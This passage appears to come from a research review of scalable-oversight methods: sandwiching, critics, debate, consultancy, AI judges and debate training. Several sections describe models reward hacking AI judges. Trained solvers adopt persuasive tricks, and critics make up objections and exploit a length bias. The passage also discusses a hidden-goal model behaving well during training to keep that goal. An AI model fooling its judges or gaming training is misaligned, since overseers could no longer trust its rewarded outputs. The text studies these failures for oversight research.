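Researchers usually get around this with a design called sandwiching. They choose a task whose correct answers are available from experts or an answer key, and a model that does the task better than non-experts. The non-experts judge the model's work with help from AI but not from the experts, whose answers are used only to score the result. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) credit the proposal to Ajeya Cotra (2021) and note that Irving and Askell anticipated it in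 2019. A weaker AI model can take the non-experts' place, which makes the experiment much cheaper but provides less evidence about human judges.

In an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, which sounds like the kind of supervision we would want.

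Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the pattern is also consistent with people answering when they know the answer and otherwise accepting what the model tells them.

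A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers on the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 25% = 47.5%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, without the person checking any of the model's answers. If the model were already right on every question the person knew, the pair would score 70%, the same as the model alone. This gain depends on people knowing the answers to questions the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as models improve.

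### Critics and early debates

Critics, such as the bug-finding assistant in Leike's example, are a simple kind of AI help. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found the same for code. Elasky and colleagues, who review this work, add that critics sometimes invent problems. They also report Saunders and colleagues' finding that larger models were better critics but produced outputs that were harder to criticise. This bears directly on bootstrapping, because a better model both improves the supervisor and makes the supervisor's job harder.

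McAleese and colleagues' critic made individual people better at finding bugs, but according to Shi and colleagues, a person working with the critic did no better than the model on its own. The critic is still useful to a person who would otherwise have worked alone, though these results do not show that the person could correct it.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer to the judge. In the most common version, the experimenters assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that beating this version shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy, in which the system chooses which answer to defend, is harder for debate to beat because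 current models usually choose the right one.

Debate did best in early studies where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports that debate beat consultancy on questions about a story hidden from the judge. The advantage weakened when the judge could see the passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extends the comparison to mathematics, code and logic problems, with weaker AI models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not reliably beat a judge answering without help.

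Hiding a story from the judge makes judging hard in an unusual way, because the judge may still recognise a quotation that settles the question. Supervising a much more capable model is probably more like judging a proof that the judge has in full but cannot follow, where quoting a line from it doesn't help.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding anything from the judge. A strong model wrote solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. In consultancy, the model then argued for its solution. In debate, a critic using the same model also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model read the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct.

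They scored the judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy rewards a judge for approving everything. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 74% accurate. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of solutions of that kind that it identifies. A judge that approves everything gets 85% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is about 43%.

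| Strong model and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions to the judge) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

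In the three pairings that benefited, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For training, approving fewer incorrect solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because approving a bad solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In all five pairings, the strong model judged solutions more accurately than it produced them (76–91% against 60–74%). That gap was not enough by itself, because debate had no effect in two of the pairings, where the judge could already assess the solution about as well as the critic could.

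The judge also had to check what the critic claimed. Elasky and colleagues measured how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, the rate was 78–100%, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did this in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge also did it less often with a critic. With a critic, these two judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

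In every pairing, either both conditions were met or neither was, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough alone. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. Still, a developer could measure both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on debate.

One critique gave nearly all the benefit. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. This is surprising because debate is supposed to work by narrowing a dispute step by step. Perhaps these tasks are too short to need the later steps, because a critic who finds a bug can immediately name the input that triggers it.

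In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 also ended up within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have got almost the same labels by asking the critic alone. A trusted judge is worth keeping because the critic might lie, but the critics in this experiment gave their own view of each solution, and their mistakes were mostly approvals of bad solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the judges would have coped with a critic that invented convincing faults.

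### People judging debates

Carro and colleagues tested people on ten scientific and technical topics that few of them would know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them.

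Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, where participants could question a single AI system arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise in the debate group was statistically significant, but more than half of it only brought the group up to 50%, the level of guessing between two options. The study had 507 participants over five experiments, and the percentages for this one fit a group of 92. In a group of that size, the final score of 57.6% is not clearly different from chance. The consultancy group started ten points higher, which makes the two changes hard to compare. The better evidence for debate is that it corrected far more beliefs than it reversed.

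Judges who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. Across participants who judged alone and those who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among the most confident 28%. Confidence could therefore help developers choose which verdicts to train on, as in Ansh's proposal to keep only confident comparisons. The accuracy of votes weighted by confidence also rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for any way of combining human judges. Carro and colleagues calculated these votes from judgements they had already collected. When people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy did not improve further.

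Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could do little except make them doubt a correct answer.

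They also gave some AI judges false beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the correct view gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge that alone held the wrong view. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges, but it is another reason not to expect much from a panel of identical models.

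These debates were short, and their difficulty came more from unfamiliar facts than from long reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The human result is reasonable evidence that debate can move people towards the truth on subjects they know little about, but much weaker evidence that people can follow a dispute over complicated research.

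### More correct answers, fewer corrections

In most debate experiments, the wrong answer has an advocate as often as the right one. In practice, supervisors more often check the work of a system that is usually right, and their main task is to catch its mistakes. Shi and colleagues studied this second situation with 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on topics such as deceptive behaviour, unsafe plans for household robots and factual claims. They collected judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

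Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

That potential gain depends on how far the errors overlap. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. If human errors were unrelated to Sonnet's, people would be right on 62.5% of those, or 21.7% of all questions. The actual figure was 12.7%, because people tend to get the same questions wrong as the model. Errors overlapped even more between two AI models, with a correlation of 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. A less accurate judge can therefore give a more useful second opinion, and people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than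 Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and people's overall accuracy fell to 61.7%. In the second, Gemini assisted through a revised version of the subtask delegation that Xu and colleagues had tested, and overall accuracy rose to 64.5%.

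On questions the assisting model had got wrong, human accuracy fell steeply in both cases, from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. Scaling the Gemini results to 1,000 questions shows how this fits with a higher overall score:

| Correct human answers | On the 634 questions Gemini gets right | On the 366 questions Gemini gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
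| With Gemini's help | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With AI help, people gained 72 correct answers where Gemini was right and lost 52 where it was wrong, so their total rose by 20, but the number of Gemini's errors they could correct fell by 40%. Always choosing correctly between Gemini's answer and the person's would have scored 766 with unaided people but only 714 with assisted ones. Copying all of Gemini's answers would score 634, which is more than unaided people scored, but would correct none of its errors.

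This is a serious problem for capability-bootstrapping methods, which need human judgement to correct what the model gets wrong. Labels that agree with the model's correct answers mostly confirm what it would have done anyway. The labels on the other 366 questions could improve it, but assistance made those labels worse. If the next model learns from them and then assists the next round of raters, its remaining mistakes become harder to remove each time. Meanwhile, measured supervision would seem to be getting better, because people who copy the model become more accurate as it improves.

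The two kinds of help seem to have failed in different ways. Sonnet's candidates sometimes included both the right answer and a wrong one that Sonnet preferred. Raters did not know which it preferred, yet those who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in a lie-detection dataset and 16% of the time in one about which of two replies a user liked better. Gemini often filled in so many of its subtasks that people had nothing to do. On cultural knowledge questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none to answer in 86.5% of sessions.

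In one example from the dataset on users' preferences, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones and received two nearly identical replies, one of which ended with a question about whether the effects resembled what the user had seen in a film. Gemini's subtasks assigned 100% confidence to the conclusions that the user's question never mentioned a film, that the reference was therefore irrelevant or made up, and that the other reply was better. All three assisted raters agreed, whereas three unassisted raters had chosen the reply that mentioned the film, as had the user. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, where the film may well have come up, so Gemini's reasoning was plausible, though it left very little room for a different opinion.

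Collecting human and AI answers separately and then choosing between them would avoid this influence, but someone has to know which to choose. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below using the better source alone. Confidence was an especially poor guide when the model repeated the same mistake. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict all five times in 39 cases where people were right, so the rule selected Sonnet's answer.

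The comparison between assisted and unassisted people is observational. Shi and colleagues collected data from the groups in separate online studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so any difference between them could be due to the method or the model. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering for the benchmark but not when assisting people. Unaided people may have looked up facts themselves and stopped doing so once an AI system offered answers, which might explain why Sonnet's candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one factual dataset. This would still be an effect of assistance, but a better assistant could probably avoid it.

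### Knowing that the system is usually right

A person who knows that an AI system is right most of the time has good reason to defer to it, and may then look mainly for evidence that it is right. To create this situation, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that they expected non-specialists to find difficult, and told them that the model, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always correct. It was right on 75% of the questions. Everyone could talk to the model, and half first had to read its arguments for both possible answers.

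Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, the opposite of what happened in the Gemini example, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. The model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so a three-point loss on the rest would cancel out a nine-point gain on those.

In the second study, people checked long answers from the same model by doing research online, and some also received guidance from the model on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People can therefore miss mistakes even when they have time and access to sources.

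One possible remedy is to show people the AI's search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which people relied on AI more appropriately when shown information this way. Another remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. Both keep the human judgement at least partly independent, but they give up some of the accuracy that comes from copying a system that is usually right.

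### Letting the models resolve it

Some researchers think the problem with debate is that it is a contest, which rewards debaters for persuading the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with a procedure based on human mediation. Two strong models start with different answers. In each turn they identify the point their disagreement depends on, reconsider the evidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final verdict.

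They compared this with debate on 620 difficult exam questions where exactly one of the two strong models had started with the right answer:

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

In tests with judges of different strengths, the weakest judges gained the most. Disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with these judges, but about three to four points lower with stronger ones.

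One of the two models was always right at the start, so choosing between their answers at random would give 50%. These judges did no better than that after the debates, and two separate arguments helped them more. But always believing the stronger model in each pair would have done slightly better than 62.1%, because that model was right on 64.6% of these questions before any discussion.

The models agreed with each other at least 96% of the time, and when they agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Weak judges did so well because the outcome hardly depended on them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and argue that debate would be just as vulnerable to dishonest ones. This argument seems too generous to their own method, since only debate gives each model a reason to expose the other's lies.

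### What judge accuracy leaves out

Accuracy can be high because the judge is good or because the AI system happened to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with OpenTrust, a deliberately bad procedure in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would give an accuracy above 90% with no supervision. A judge who accepts any answer on which two models agree is doing nearly the same thing.

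They propose to measure how much better an AI system does by telling the truth. One runs the procedure twice, with the system arguing for the true answer the first time and the false answer the second time. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of p(true) in the first run and the false answer a probability of p(false) in the second, the agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

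A judge who believes an honest argument with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6 gives an ASD of about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero and the system gains nothing by being honest.

Suppose one judge is trusting and another is sceptical, and that the AI system they supervise is honest 95% of the time. The last two columns show the average probability each judge gives to the truth:

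| Judge | Belief in an honest argument | Belief in a dishonest argument | ASD | System honest 95% of the time | System always lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 91% | 10% |
| Sceptical | 70% | 30% | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |

In a test with today's mostly honest models, a judge that trusts the AI would be far more accurate than a less trusting one. But the trusting judge gives the AI almost no reason to stay honest, and would nearly always be wrong if the AI became dishonest.

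When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the two runs produce the same transcript, so ASD measures the same thing as the judge's score. The two measures differ for consultancy and most other kinds of help, where accuracy depends on how often the AI system chooses to argue for the truth. In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no help, apparently because the consultant could persuade the judge to accept false answers.

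ASD has its own weakness, because someone has to instruct a model to argue for the false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models imitating dishonesty reasonably well. A model prompted to lie has not been trained against this judge, so it may be much easier to catch than one that was rewarded in training whenever the judge believed its lies.

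## Training models on AI-assisted judgements

Researchers usually test a judge on answers from a model that has never trained against it. Using the judge's verdicts as a reward changes the model's answers, so a judge that does well in every test before training can still teach the model the wrong thing.

### Why an accurate judge can fail in training

Suppose an AI judge scores a model's answers to mathematics problems from 0 to 1. Before training, 60% of the answers are correct and score 0.9. Almost all the others contain ordinary mistakes and score 0.2. One answer in a thousand is wrong but has a feature that always leads the judge to score it 1. A developer who checked 500 random scores would have a 61% chance of seeing no such answer, and would probably think the judge was reliable.

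The formula that Shapira and colleagues used for an idealised form of RLHF shows what training does to this mixture. As before, β is how strongly training favours high scores:

| β | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Answers that fool the judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 99.5% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 1.00 |

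At first, training works very well, because correct answers are common and score far above ordinary mistakes. Answers that fool the judge score only slightly higher than correct ones, so they replace correct answers only much later. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who sees only the scores can't tell when to stop. Real training can be worse, since a model may discover new ways to fool the judge.

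Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind in their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents this. In every set-up they tried, a single model trained directly on an AI judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge.

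In every round, a capability-bootstrapping method risks training a model to exploit its judge's mistakes. Suppose model 1 judges model 2 during training, and model 2 then judges model 3. If model 2 has learned to get bad answers past model 1, it may also score such answers highly as a judge, and model 3 would then be trained on less reliable judgements than its developers think. If each round had a 95% chance of avoiding this problem, the chance of avoiding it across ten rounds would be only about 60%.

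### Written principles and AI preferences

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that an AI model gives the judgements. Developers can fit a reward model to the AI's preferences, or have the AI score each answer directly during training.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to make a model harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. The procedure has six steps:

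1. Developers write a list of principles in ordinary language, called a constitution. A principle might ask for the answer that is less harmful or more honest.
2. A model that already follows instructions answers prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.
3. The same model receives its answer along with one of the principles, criticises the answer and rewrites it. It can repeat this with other principles.
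4. Developers train a model to imitate the final versions.
5. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. An AI judge reads both, together with a principle, and picks the better one.
6. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and run reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues also included human preferences about which answers were more helpful.

Steps 2 to 4 give reinforcement learning a better starting point, since the model already avoids most answers the judge would reject. Bai and colleagues saw mild reward hacking at the end of the process, where models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers.

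As a model becomes more capable, it can get better at judging answers against a principle. Suppose the principle is to choose the answer less likely to endanger the user's health. A weak model might reject an answer that recommends a poison, while a stronger one might also detect that two ordinary medicines are dangerous together. Many human labelers would miss the dangerous combination, so in this case improving the model also improves the supervision.

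But the principles do not improve by themselves. The principle about health, for example, doesn't say how much risk users may choose to accept, so a model has to fill the gap with whatever it picked up in training. A more capable model will probably do this more consistently and with better arguments, but that doesn't make it more likely that people would agree with the result. Developers can rewrite a principle when they dislike how the model interprets it, but they will notice problems only in cases they can judge. Constitutional AI is therefore capability-bootstrapping where a model applies the principles, but fixed-strength where people write them and check the results.

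Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a similar division of labour for debate training. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, but would no longer judge the AI's outputs directly.

### Why developers use AI judges

For many tasks, there is no practical alternative to training on AI-assisted judgements. Elasky and colleagues report that training for tasks such as creative writing relies substantially on labels from human experts, ratings from language models, or both (citing 2025 reports by Moonshot AI and by Yang and colleagues). Human labels also take time to collect, and by then the model may be giving different kinds of answers from those that people labelled.

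Speed matters even more for AI agents. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, which nobody could read quickly enough to reward it during training. Even programming, where tests can check a lot, has parts that need judgement, such as whether the code will be easy to maintain. They also worry that a model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might learn that ends justify means in general, not just that these tests are easy to change.

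They expect developers will use each generation of AI systems to reward the next. This is their best guess about the future, and they do not claim that Google DeepMind trains its models this way today.

### Debaters trained on short stories

Most experiments on debate have used models that were already trained. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to debate questions about stories. The judge could see only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. At each turn, they generated two possible speeches, played out the rest of the debate after each one, and trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

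The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. The standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

Over training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with it from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Across versions, win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants were apparently learning what convinced one particular judge.

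This is a good argument for having an opponent during training, but weaker evidence for the usual explanation of why debate works. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading side-by-side arguments from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, did as well as longer ones. The opponent may have helped mostly by making empty arguments look bad in comparison.

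Arnesen and colleagues also told each debater which answer to defend, so their experiment can't show whether debate training makes a model more likely to give the right answer when it can choose. Developers would use debate training mainly to get that effect.

### Better solutions, worse criticism

Two experiments from 2026 let the model choose its answer. In both, a solver wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic responded, and a weaker AI judge's verdict determined the reward. Researchers used the correct answers to measure the results but not to train the solver or critic.

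In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The solver can improve even when the critic misleads the judge. Suppose the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but the solver's expected reward is still four times as high when it is right. Its accuracy can keep rising as long as some difference in reward remains detectable despite the judge's random errors.

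Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the other experiment, and their paper has the same title as the Google DeepMind post. They note a limitation in the work by Wells and colleagues, whose model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit.

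### Debate against reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and a more capable model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. One round of training worked like this:

1. The model, acting as the solver, reasoned in private and then wrote a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acted as the critic and wrote a response of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
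3. The smaller model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver earned the share of votes in its favour and the critic earned the rest. With six votes out of eight, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Reinforcement learning updated the model in both roles, while the judge stayed the same throughout.

After training, a developer would need only the solver's first answer. The baseline was RLAIF with the same judge but no critic. A model trained directly on the correct answers served as an approximate upper limit.

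They measured reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is about 0.69. If it later accepts all 70 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 87% to 76%, but its MCC falls to about 0.39. A falling MCC during training was their sign of reward hacking.

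| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the correct answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. More importantly, it kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined. On a task without known answers, nobody could stop the training at the right moment, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much more useful than one that reaches the peak briefly.

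The solver without a critic learned persuasive tricks unrelated to mathematics. One appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. This reduced the model's ability to solve unseen problems more than its ability to get high rewards from the judge. They suggest that the judge may have much the same weakness on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on every task.

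The statistical evidence is limited. There were three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or instructions, and one run with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate training also updated the solver more slowly. For stability, it used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the extra stability might come from these slower updates instead of from the critic, although slower training alone would not obviously produce a higher peak.

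### Weak judges and bad instructions

The most encouraging result for bootstrapping came from an experiment with a weakened judge. Its private reasoning was turned off and its response was limited to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable during training, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With both the critique and the reply, training with the weakened judge produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single critique. Help from a more capable model made up for much of the judge's weakness, as a capability-bootstrapping method is supposed to do. The normal judge did not benefit from the solver's reply.

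Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. The solver soon learned to ignore this instruction during training, and with a critic its peak performance was similar to that of a solver with normal instructions. They call this a relatively mild test. A model can drop an instruction as soon as following it lowers its reward, whereas a model with a hidden goal could behave well during training to keep that goal. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect debate to help only if training starts before the models are misaligned enough to cooperate against the judge.

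It is unclear how much of the benefit requires the critic to improve along with the solver. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, keeping the critic fixed throughout training was no better than having no critic. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected the best of several outputs as a substitute for training that takes less compute, and found that rounds of criticism raised accuracy but optimising the critic added little. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid most of the instability of training two opponents. But a solver that keeps improving might eventually learn to get past a fixed critic, as it does with a fixed judge.

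### What the critic learned

The critic also exploited the judge, which favoured long responses. Without a word limit, the critic's responses became longer and it won nearly every debate. Accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

Even with the limit, the critic mixed real objections with quibbles about wording and emphatic demands. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. With the weakened judge, the critic often made up objections.

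Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, provided the solver's first answer gets better. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of guilt. This is reasonable if the critic can make a much stronger case from real flaws than from invented ones. But the word limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge can also stop it from explaining a subtle flaw. A hundred words may be enough to point out a mistake in a competition problem, but probably not to show why a long safety argument fails.

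A separate experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

Having the judge choose the better of two solutions did not help either. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time. This test was preliminary and had no separate problems for evaluation, but it is worth following up because RLHF and Constitutional AI both rely on comparisons.

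### Do models pass on their own mistakes?

One objection to training models on AI-assisted judgements is that an AI judge will approve the mistakes it would have made itself. A model trained on those judgements will learn the same mistakes and pass them on when it later acts as a judge.

A model can become better than its judge, so the strongest form of the objection is wrong. In the baseline of Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve 66.7% of the unseen problems, but a model trained only on its verdicts reached 72.6% before its accuracy declined. The judge could evidently recognise some good solutions that it would not have found itself. The objection is more convincing for mistakes that the judge and the model share.

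Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. This overrated less accurate models, because some of their mistakes matched the judge's. It underrated more accurate models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. If these judgements were used for training, the second error would push a model that is more accurate than its judge towards the judge's mistakes.

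To study shared mistakes directly, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often anyway:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of κ also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

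AI judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them by this measure, even after correcting for the models' accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%). Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In weak-to-strong experiments, student models gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. If models keep becoming more similar, training one on another's judgements may therefore produce smaller and smaller gains.

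Goel and colleagues measured similarity using multiple-choice questions and found only that it correlates with favourable marks. Showing that similarity causes those marks would require making a model less similar to its judge without also making it worse.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, two judges would both be wrong on about 5% of cases, so more than half of each judge's mistakes would also be the other's.

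When judges make correlated errors, their effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three judges here, ρ was 0.56, so they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Across the six frontier models tested, errors were about as correlated between companies as among three Gemini models.

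Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with a different kind of AI judge and found correlated errors there too. The reference labels could account for some of this, since human raters sometimes disagreed and may have followed unwritten conventions. When several AI judges all disagree with a label, the label may be wrong.

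### Evidence from outside the loop

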